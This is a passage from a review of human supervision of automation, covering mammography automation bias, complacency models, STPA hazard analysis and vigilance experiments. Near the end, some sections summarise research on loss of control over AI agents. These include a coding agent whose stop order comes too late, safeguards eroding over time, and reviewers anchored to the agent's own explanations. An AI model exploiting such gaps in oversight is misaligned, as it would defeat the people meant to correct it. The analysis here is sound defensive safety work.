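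The trial included few cancers that the tool had missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a follow-up using a set of images in which the tool had missed 20 of 30 cancers. Twenty readers examined the images with the tool's marks and 19 others without them. The results below leave out six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays.

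| What the tool did | Cancers missed by readers with the tool | Cancers missed by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Left the images unmarked | 67% | 46% |
| Marked only the wrong places | 45% | 33% |
| Marked the cancer | 19% | 10% |
| All 24 cancers | 39% | 27% |

Both groups saw the same cancers, so shared difficulty cannot explain the gap. The tool most likely changed how readers behaved, but the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, which weakens the evidence. Readers with the tool also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly and recalled slightly fewer healthy patients, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Neither difference was statistically significant. The gap was widest for unmarked images, as expected if readers took the absence of marks as a sign of health.

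The tool marked most images, including those of healthy patients, so readers were right to treat an unmarked image as less likely to show cancer. When Alberdi and colleagues watched readers at work, some gave the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall a patient. The data cannot show whether readers searched unmarked images less thoroughly (complacency) or noticed something suspicious but trusted the tool over their own judgement (automation bias).

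The average effect also hid differences between readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the original trial, grouping readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases without the tool. With the tool, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The second result needs confirmation because it comes from only six readers and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. If it holds, giving every reader the same tool could make a hospital's best readers miss more of the difficult cancers.

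The mammography data give firm evidence that the same cases tend to be difficult for both the person and the machine, and weaker evidence that using the machine changes how the person behaves. The data come from one kind of tool, now over two decades old, and from tests in which cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. The exact figures would not apply to a car, but they show that even a person and a machine can make strongly correlated errors.

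### When better automation helps less than expected

Strigini and colleagues noted that readers might become less attentive as a tool became more reliable. A simple formula shows how much of an improvement this could cancel out. Let m be the rate at which the machine fails, and suppose that the operator misses a failure with probability:

h = c × m^(−a)

Here c is a constant and a measures how strongly attention depends on the machine's reliability. If a is zero, reliability makes no difference. The larger a is, the more failures the operator misses as they become rarer. An accident requires both failures, so the accident rate is:

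m × h = c × m^(1−a)

The table shows what happens when engineers make the machine fail ten times less often.

| Value of a | Operator's chance of missing a failure | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10 times fewer |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times higher | 3.2 times fewer |
| 1 | 10 times higher | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times higher | 1.6 times more |

Better automation still reduces accidents as long as a is below 1. Suppose a system fails in 1 of 100 encounters and its driver misses 5 per cent of the failures, so that 5 in 10,000 encounters end in a collision. If a is 0.5, an update that cuts failures to 1 in 1,000 encounters raises the share the driver misses to about 16 per cent. The collision rate falls to 1.6 in 10,000, but it would have fallen to 0.5 if the driver had stayed as attentive as before.

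A researcher could estimate *a* by measuring misses at two levels of reliability, then dividing the logarithm of the factor by which misses rose by the logarithm of the factor by which faults fell. If misses doubled when faults became ten times rarer, *a* would be about 0.3.

This is a toy model, and real attention may not follow this curve. The model breaks down at very low fault rates, because the probability of missing a failure cannot exceed 1. In the example, the driver would miss every failure once the system failed in 1 of 40,000 encounters. Below that rate, her attention could not get any worse, so accidents would again fall in proportion to faults.

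The model also assumes that operators know how reliable the machine is. But they can respond only to what they notice, and they may take months to adjust. Strigini and colleagues thought that screening readers might never notice an improvement in their tool, because fewer than 1 in 100 screened women have cancer and the tool misses few of those cancers. A driver whose car often brakes late would learn how reliable it is much faster.

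Accidents can also fall more slowly than system failures when operators stay just as attentive, because some situations are hard for both the system and the operator. In the two-situation example, an update that eliminated every system failure in easy encounters would reduce system failures by 9 per cent but collisions by only about a quarter of one per cent. A company that sees this pattern therefore cannot assume that its customers have become complacent.

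### Expected loss and the Knight Capital failure

In 2026, two papers proposed ways to account for the person as well as the machine. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from an automated decision as:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A. E[S|H] is the average severity of the harm. The level of automation runs from 0 to 1 and depends on who makes the decision, how easily a person can override it and how quickly anyone would detect a failure.

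The middle term is the formula's main strength. Like the driver's branch in an event tree, it covers only cases in which the system has already failed. In one invented example, a lender's software makes an error in 3 per cent of 1,000 loan decisions a month, and each error that gets through costs 50,000 dollars. The lender loses 1.275 million dollars a month if 85 per cent of the errors get through, but 225,000 dollars if human reviewers let only 15 per cent through.

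Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. They acknowledge that this may be false, since a company might test a highly automated system more carefully, or such a system might handle more decisions and more unusual cases. Measuring the failure rate separately at each level of automation would fix this problem fairly easily.

A dependence in the other direction causes more trouble. Srivastava and Sah treat the failure rate and the chance that people stop a failure as separate targets for investment, but people can become complacent when failures are rare. Suppose the lender's improved software makes a tenth as many errors. If reviewers still let 15 per cent through, the monthly loss would fall to 22,500 dollars. If their attention declined as in the toy model with a = 0.5, they would let 47 per cent through, and the loss would be about 71,000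 dollars. To represent this, the middle term would have to depend on the failure rate as well as on the level of automation.

Their main case study is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old, unused code. The software traded automatically with little human monitoring and lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Srivastava and Sah estimate the most the firm could have lost at 500 million dollars, set the level of automation at 0.9, and calculate:

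440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × 500 million

This gives a P(F) of 0.98, which they mistakenly interpret as near-certain failure each time the firm installed software. An expected loss is an average over all installations, including those where nothing went wrong, while 440 million dollars is what one failure cost. By the same reasoning, a fire that destroys most of a house would mean that the house had been almost certain to burn. If only 1 installation in 1,000 failed, the expected loss would be 450,000 dollars per installation, and the one that failed could still have cost 440 million.

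Estimating P(F) would require counting the firm's similar installations and how many of them failed. The calculation also uses 0.9, a score for the level of automation, as if it were the probability that a failure leads to harm. Srivastava and Sah's estimates of the savings from better testing or oversight start from the same 0.98, so they are no more reliable. The two authors also suggest that heavy automation may have discouraged Knight from testing its software properly. If so, the assumption that the failure rate is independent of automation does not hold in their case study.

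### Whether a mediocre checker helps

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to judging AI systems by their accuracy alone. The target is a benchmark of laboratory safety whose developers considered current models unsafe to deploy, partly because none exceeded 70 per cent accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour argues that a model with that accuracy could still be valuable as a second check on a researcher's work. If the researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and the model misses 30 per cent, both miss only:

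0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

For a tired researcher who misses half of the hazards, the same calculation reduces the misses from 50 to 15 per cent.

Radpour describes the errors of people and AI as weakly correlated, but the multiplication assumes no correlation at all, and the paper does not measure these errors. Radpour argues that a language model does not get tired or stop noticing familiar dangers. This removes some shared causes of failure, but others remain. For example, the researcher and the model may both miss a hazard that the written procedure omits.

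In the mammography trial, errors by the tool and the unaided readers had a correlation of about 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 is the maximum. With the same correlation, about 14 per cent of hazards would get past both the researcher and the model, instead of 6. That is still fewer than the 20 per cent the researcher would miss alone, so Radpour's basic point holds. A second check cannot increase the number of missed hazards as long as the researcher works just as carefully and acts on the model's correct warnings.

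The researcher may work less carefully because the model is there. If the researcher and the model make errors independently, the researcher's miss rate could rise from 20 to 67 per cent before it cancelled out the model's help. If their errors are correlated as in the mammography trial, and the model goes on catching the same share of the researcher's misses, a rise to only about 29 per cent would cancel it out.

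Radpour recognises that errors are most dangerous when people defer to a wrong answer, but says that human and AI errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. The mammography tool only advised, yet its errors were strongly correlated with its users' errors. Radpour also treats false alarms mainly as a nuisance. In the mammography studies, frequent false marks made it harder for readers to recognise the correct ones, and made an unmarked image more reassuring than it should have been.

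Radpour's better evidence is a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. Because the study measured doctors and AI working together, its results include the effects of any correlation between their errors and any change in the doctors' behaviour. Radpour recommends that benchmarks also measure joint performance. For laboratory hazards, testers could have researchers and the model check the same experiments separately, and count the hazards that both miss. Similar researchers, assigned at random, could then check those experiments with the model's answers in front of them.

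## Hazard analysis based on control instead of component failure

The methods described so far identify failures, such as a valve that sticks or a driver who looks away. Nancy Leveson argues that accidents also happen when every part works as designed, because nobody made sure that the parts would be safe together. Her accident model, STAMP, and the hazard analysis built on it, STPA, start from how people and software control a system, and treat a broken part as only one way to lose that control.

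### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The catalyst was already in the reactor, but the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

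The program had followed its instructions and the relief valve had worked, so more reliable parts would not have helped. An analyst could draw a fault tree for this accident, but only after thinking of the combination of events that caused it. Leveson complains that many fault trees instead contain a box marked "Software Fails", which she calls useless and misleading. The plant needed a rule that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts flowing into the reactor. To follow that rule, the programmers would have had to make the program always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

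Leveson also counts the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, as an accident of this kind. Its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had landed. Whether anything failed depends on the definition of "failure", since an engineer could fairly say that the requirements did. Leveson's practical point holds under either definition, because the remedy is a better requirement, which a more reliable sensor or processor would not provide.

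Adding backups can make a system less reliable. In flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the code that managed the two versions, which was more complex than the control software itself.

### Control loops and process models

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is based on the safety constraint, a rule that keeps the system out of hazardous states. A controller is any person, program or organisation that enforces such rules by sending commands to what it controls, and it receives feedback in return. In a car, the software controls the brakes and the driver supervises the software. The manufacturer and the regulator are also controllers, but they receive feedback much more slowly. Leveson notes that a standard can take years to change.

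Every controller needs a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the current state of the thing it controls and how that state can change. A thermostat's model may consist of one or two variables. More complex software stores its model as values and rules, and a person's model is a set of beliefs.

STAMP treats an operator's wrong belief and a wrong value stored in software the same way. Suppose a car's software has the lane ahead stored as clear when a vehicle is standing in it, and the driver believes that the car has detected the vehicle. Neither brakes, and not braking makes sense given the stored value and the driver's belief. The analyst therefore asks what information produced each error and how the designers could have corrected it. At Three Mile Island, for example, a misleading lamp caused the operators' wrong belief about the relief valve.

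A person who supervises automation also needs a model of the automation itself. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with an R. One of the pilots typed R into the flight computer, which used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson cites surveys in which many operators of advanced systems did not understand how their automation worked.

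She also rejects the argument that software that only gives advice is not critical to safety. Such software still controls the process through the person who acts on its advice, as the mammography tool did when readers took an unmarked image as a sign of health.

Complacency and automation bias both fit into this scheme. A driver builds her model of the car from feedback, so after months of smooth braking she expects it to brake next time. A complacent driver stops collecting feedback from the road, while one with automation bias discounts it. The analysis therefore includes the effect of the car's past reliability, which the standard human error methods leave out, but it does not measure how strong that effect is.

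### STPA on the stopped vehicle

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the four stages of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in order. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and then works out the loss scenarios that could lead to those actions.

When a car comes upon a stopped vehicle, the loss to prevent is death or injury, and the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, that the car must keep a safe distance. A second constraint is that if the car gets too close, something must detect this and make the car brake or steer away.

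The control structure below adds a driver-monitoring system, which uses a camera inside the car to check where the driver is looking.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brakes, steers and accelerates | Cameras, radar, speed sensors |
| Driver | Uses the pedals and wheel; switches the software on and off | View of the road, dashboard, feel of the car |
| Driver-monitoring system | Alerts the driver | Camera facing the driver |

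The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows this for one type of command from each controller, on the assumption that touching the brake pedal switches off the driving software and pressing the accelerator overrides the software's braking.

| How the command is unsafe | Driving software | Driver | Driver-monitoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Does not brake for the stopped vehicle | Does not brake when the software has not | Gives no alert while the driver reads a message |
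| Given when it creates a hazard | Brakes hard for a shadow, with a lorry close behind | Presses the accelerator while the software is braking | Alerts a driver who is watching the road, so that she looks down |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Starts to brake when the car is too close to stop | Waits for the car to brake, then brakes too late | Sounds when there is no longer time to stop |
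| Wrong duration | Releases the brakes when the camera briefly loses the vehicle | Taps the brake, then lifts her foot and expects the software to finish | Stops when she touches the wheel, though she is still reading |

The driver who presses the accelerator makes an error of commission, which the earlier fault tree left out. At this stage the analyst ignores how likely each action is and whether another safeguard would compensate for it.

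The last stage is to explain how each unsafe action could occur. Some loss scenarios involve ordinary failures, such as a dirty camera or worn brakes. In others, every component works. Suppose the designers made the software ignore stationary objects at motorway speed so that it would not brake for signs and bridges. The driver sees the stopped vehicle in good time but waits for the car to brake, because it has braked behind every moving queue for months. The monitoring system gives no warning because her eyes are on the road. All three process models are wrong. The software's model does not include the stopped vehicle, the driver's has the car about to brake, and the monitoring system's treats looking at the road as being ready to act.

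Some arithmetic shows how little time this driver has. Assume that the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) and normally slows for a queue at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is then:

v²/2a = 30²/(2 × 3) = 150 metres

Nothing looks unusual until the car is 150 metres from the vehicle, where it would normally start braking. An emergency stop at 7.5 metres per second squared takes 60 metres, and a reaction time of one second adds another 30, so the driver must realise that something is wrong while she is at least 90 metres away. That gives her 60 metres, or two seconds, to notice that the car has not braked. If the car normally braked harder, at 4.5 metres per second squared, it would start only 100 metres away and she would have a third of a second.

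In the fault tree, this driver would come under "looking but reacts too late", which has a fixed probability of 0.002. But the scenario shows that this probability depends on how the car usually brakes. An update that made the car brake later and harder could raise it, even if the software missed no more vehicles than before.

The analyst turns the scenarios into further constraints for the designers:

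- The car must show the driver whether it will brake for an object ahead, and must do so before the point at which it would normally start braking.
- The monitoring system must not treat eyes on the road as sufficient evidence that the driver is ready to act.
- The software must not stop braking when the driver touches the pedal unless it tells her so.

Engineers can test a car against each of these. But a display that shows which objects the car has detected may be wrong, and a driver may trust it over what she sees on the road, so the analyst has to add the display to the control structure and repeat the stages.

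### Uses on robots and AI agents

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, by Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), applies STPA to people in close contact with a machine. MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms, holds patients in position for a breast X-ray if they have little upper-body strength. Staff cannot hold these patients themselves because of the radiation. The team worked with radiographers, radiologists and potential users to describe the procedure, then divided it into eight stages. They used SHARD, a version of the hazard and operability study for computer systems, to look for technical faults, and STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

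A radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or take the X-ray before the patient is steady. A patient might move before the robot's arms have returned to a safe position. The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any stage, including trusting the automation too much. Many of the hazards involved no broken component and came from bad timing or from misunderstanding what the robot was doing.

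To prevent these errors, Stefanakos and colleagues changed the requirements rather than relying on training. The robot must wait for a patient to settle after a change of posture and check her position again after an interruption. However, they treat over-trust as a general tendency and do not consider whether it would grow as the robot proved reliable. It is also not yet known whether the new requirements prevent harm to real patients.

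Learned models are harder to analyse this way because a neural network has no separate rules for an analyst to inspect. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. As an example, they divided a simulated delivery drone's flight into phases and listed the unsafe control actions for avoiding obstacles, such as turning too late or too weakly. They then ran simulations to find out when these actions occurred.

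In still air, the drone got past a tree in all 20 flights. It succeeded in 55 per cent of flights in a wind of 9 metres per second and in 40 per cent at 18 metres per second. Most failures at 9 metres per second came from steering too weakly or too strongly. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

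That conclusion is more favourable than the results support. The drone failed in 5 per cent of flights at 4.5 metres per second, and even in still air it sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which is a hazard by the paper's own definition. Twenty flights without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent, by the 3/n rule. The more useful result is that the team could use the list of unsafe actions to choose tests, which then produced rates. The team later retrained the drone in stronger winds but did not report how it performed afterwards.

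Other researchers have applied STPA to the organisations that run AI systems. Mylius analysed the safeguards around an AI agent working inside a company and found causes ranging from a software bug to commercial pressure to keep the agent running.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts for analysts, limited to one simple loop in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system already in operation. If the supervisors' process model underestimates the system, their safeguards will be too weak for what it can do, and if it overestimates the system, they will rely on it for tasks beyond its ability. The paper also describes organisations that, like complacent drivers, relax their safety rules after a quiet period because they mistake good luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary.

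*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), examines a typical AI company whose coding agent changes the company's own software. The team had no access to a real company's operations and reconstructed the example from public documents. In one STPA scenario, the safety staff recognise a problem and correctly order the agent to be stopped, but the approval procedure takes so long that the damage is already done.

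They also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks for how normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause harm. Staff might drop alert rules that have never caught a real problem and grant more exceptions to the agent's restrictions, while each reviewer has more code to check. Each change may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. In the beta-factor model, the share of failures that get past all the safeguards together would grow over time, while an analyst might still be using the original figure.

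In another of their scenarios, automation bias may lead a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code to check only whether the code does what the explanation says. More time might not help, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice, and say that confirming it would require records that only the companies hold.

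### Tracing a failure from the machine to the operator

STPA starts with a hazard and works back to its causes. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) starts with a single exchange between a person and a machine and traces a failure both back to its causes and forward to its effects. The analyst draws the activities of each side in parallel, marks the points where information crosses between them, and asks how each exchange could go wrong. A general list of problems, such as output that changes too easily and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, helps with this step. The analyst adapts the list to the system before tracing causes and effects.

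Larwood and colleagues invented an example in which an AI system recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It draws on an incident in December 2023, when a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, and the AI recommends a new order that the controller cannot understand in time. They suggest two possible causes. The situation may be at the edge of what the system was designed for, or small changes in the data may keep altering the recommendation.

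Larwood and colleagues describe two ways the controller might respond to the system's recommendation. The controller might accept it without understanding it, which they call misuse. After several such experiences, the controller might instead start ignoring the system's recommendations altogether, which they call disuse. The analysis thus includes the effect of past performance on later behaviour, but only for a machine that performs badly. An analyst could use the same diagram to follow a long run of good recommendations that leads the controller to stop checking them. Larwood and colleagues do suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the system's advice, which could help detect either problem.

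### Labour, judgement and completeness

STPA takes a lot of work. The stopped-vehicle example has only three controllers with one type of command each, yet it produces 12 unsafe control actions. A car with 50 commands would produce about 200, or 600 loss scenarios at three per action. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) had participants map only the control structure of a system because the full method was so complex. The researchers later used the results in a full STPA.

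Mylius replies that analysts can start with the worst losses and reuse much of the work for similar systems. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. According to the published account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be a good return on the effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who wrote the account also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Language models may also reduce the labour. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest loss scenarios, but they warn that its suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider.

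The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards in the same documents, but reply that STPA puts these judgements on paper, where other people can check them. Leveson makes a related point about older methods. For the Cali crash, she lists seven explanations for why the pilot typed R, from haste in the cockpit to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. All seven fit the events, so an investigator who picks one as the cause is also making a judgement. Her example shows that the older methods are subjective too, but it does not make STPA any more consistent.

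There is also no test of whether an STPA is complete. Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard, and Senczyszyn and colleagues say the same of their version. Mylius argues that going through every command systematically makes gaps easier to find than an unstructured discussion does, which is plausible for commands in the diagram. But if the analyst leaves out a passenger who might grab the wheel, or an update that the car installs overnight, the later stages may not reveal the omission. Only comparative trials can show whether analysts find more hazards with STPA than with other methods.

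### Whether to estimate probabilities

STPA does not produce probabilities, and Leveson thinks many of the usual ones are worse than having none. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that calculations based on component failures do not suit systems controlled by software or by people making complex decisions. Analysts either leave these factors out or invent a number for convenience. The Therac-25 fault tree, which gave unexplained probabilities for computer errors, is a good example.

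Leveson also objects to treating related failures as independent. During the disastrous 1984 leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, several safeguards were out of action at once, including the refrigeration unit and the flare tower. An analyst who multiplied their separate failure probabilities would have judged this combination extremely unlikely. Leveson traces the failures to management and engineering decisions with common causes. Cost cutting had reduced staff and delayed maintenance.

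In another of Leveson's examples, a US Air Force system had a relief valve and a backup, which the operator was supposed to open if the main valve stayed shut. The operator sent the command to open the main valve, and the indicator lights came on, but they showed only that power had reached the valve. The valve had not opened. The operator believed it had and left the backup closed, and the system exploded. An extensive probabilistic risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but no one had thought to include the wiring error. Leveson adds that if engineers had known about the error, they should have fixed it instead of giving it a probability.

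These examples are a strong argument against trusting a calculation that leaves out shared causes and design errors, but a weaker one against using probabilities at all. An analyst can allow for dependence if there is data to estimate it. Engineers can correct a wiring error, but they cannot entirely remove a camera's difficulty with darkness or a driver's tendency to stop watching. Someone still has to decide whether to spend money on a better radar or a better driver-monitoring system, and whether the car is safe enough to sell. Without an estimate of how often each problem causes a collision, they have to rely on an unstated guess.

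Supporters of STPA for AI systems give a narrower reason for avoiding numbers. Mylius says that expert judgement may be the best guide when there is little data and no precedent for the harm. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their scenarios because public documents would not support estimates of likelihood, and they leave the ranking to people with access to a company's records. This reasoning is weaker for cars, because braking for a stopped vehicle is a simple action that drivers perform often, and researchers can count how often drivers fail to do it.

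An analyst can therefore use STPA to decide what to measure. For the stopped vehicle, one useful figure is the share of drivers who see the obstacle but wait too long for the car to brake, measured after a week with the system and again after six months. An event tree needs a probability like this for the driver's branch. A manufacturer would have to measure it again after any update that changed when the car normally starts to slow down.

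## Experiments on people who supervise automation

In the 1940s, when British radar operators were missing submarines during long watches, psychologists began measuring how well people detect rare events. Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. In two-hour sessions they missed more double steps as time went on, and much of the increase came within the first half-hour.

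### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used Mackworth's results to question how engineers automate process plants. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

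Taking over is also harder than controlling the process all along. Manual skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. She also lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

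Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the plant should do it automatically. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening, provided they practise regularly. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, and argued that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and failure would be unacceptable. A car's failure to detect a stopped vehicle belongs to this last group.

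### Constant and changing reliability

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while the computer watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The computer missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those.

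For some participants, the computer caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were detecting substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those in the switching group.

When participants only had to monitor the automation, they caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This fits an earlier simulation of air traffic control, in which people with a computer aid were no worse at spotting the conflicts it missed than people without one. The result also suggests that Bainbridge's half-hour limit is too strict as a general rule. How quickly attention fades probably depends on how visible the failures are and how often they happen, and Mackworth's double steps were hard to see.

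The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains both problems in terms of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. The operator shifts her attention from the automated task to the manual ones, and every uneventful stretch gives her more reason to do so. Automation bias also involves attention, since a person can look straight at evidence that contradicts the machine without taking it in. The review found this bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person may not remove it.

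On this account, a driver holding a phone is at greater risk than one with nothing else to do. Locking the phone would help, but the driver may still tire of watching. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people got worse at detecting hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, so supervising a car can be hard work even when the driver looks idle.

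The main result of the 1993 experiment came from comparing constant reliability with changing reliability, not high with low, so it does not provide a value for the exponent *a* in the earlier formula for how attention declines as a machine improves. If constancy matters more than the level of reliability, people could also become complacent about a mediocre system that makes mistakes at a steady rate.

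### More automation and worse recovery

Other experiments varied how much of a task the machine did. In medicine, for example, a machine could alert staff to abnormal symptoms, offer a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver the drug itself. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of these experiments in a meta-analysis. They found what they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* explains that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

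Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
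| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when the automation went from providing information to choosing what to do. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. Partial driving automation is the riskier kind, because it both decides to brake and applies the brakes.

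The evidence about failures is limited, because only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after the automation failed. Five of those nine found that more automation made performance worse. The figure of −0.90 comes from two experiments by the same research group. A rank correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so an analyst cannot convert any of these figures into the probability that a person misses a failure.

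### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provided little evidence about skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only the one with air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

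*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved. They did not become worse at dealing with failures, and their workload did not fall, although the lumberjack effect predicts both.

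Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this experiment had never failed. The computer guided crews through their procedures and continued to do so correctly when a valve in the simulated plant would not close. The experiment was like a test of whether drivers who use lane-keeping can cope with a burst tyre. Such a test is useful, but it does not show how they would cope if the lane-keeping steered them off the road.

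The reply also criticised the measurements. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

The reply's point that the computer never failed is convincing. The experiment shows that reliable guidance need not make crews worse at handling a plant fault, but it does not test what they would do if the guidance were wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about the use of students still stands, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the effect applies to real work. The effect has some support outside the student laboratory. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, used expert operators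 and a realistic simulation of three levels of automation, and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that automation can be placed on a single scale. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Several of these airlines dropped the levels after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that cannot be ranked from least to most automated. This is a problem for risk formulas that use one score for the level of automation, such as the one applied to Knight Capital, because two systems with the same score could fail in very different ways, and people could have a much better chance of noticing the failure in one than in the other.

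### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Experiments at Volvo nearly reproduced the stopped-vehicle example. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 106 drivers on a test track in a car that steered itself, held its speed and kept its distance from a car in front. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane.

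The three experiments gave drivers different amounts of help:

| Experiment | Instructions | Reminders to supervise | Object | Car avoided it by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short and general | None | Inflatable car | Yes |
| 2 | Detailed, in writing | Warning if the driver looked away too much | Rubbish bag | No |
| 3 | Training about a week earlier, with videos | Improved warning, or one that also required hands on the wheel | Inflatable car or rubbish bag | No |

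In all three experiments, the researchers told drivers to supervise the car throughout and said they could steer or brake at any time. In the second, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, which gave drivers an early sign that it could make mistakes. In the third, the training covered the car's limitations and the kinds of danger drivers should watch for.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, of the 76 drivers whose car did not avoid the object by itself, 21 (28 per cent) hit it, all while looking at it.

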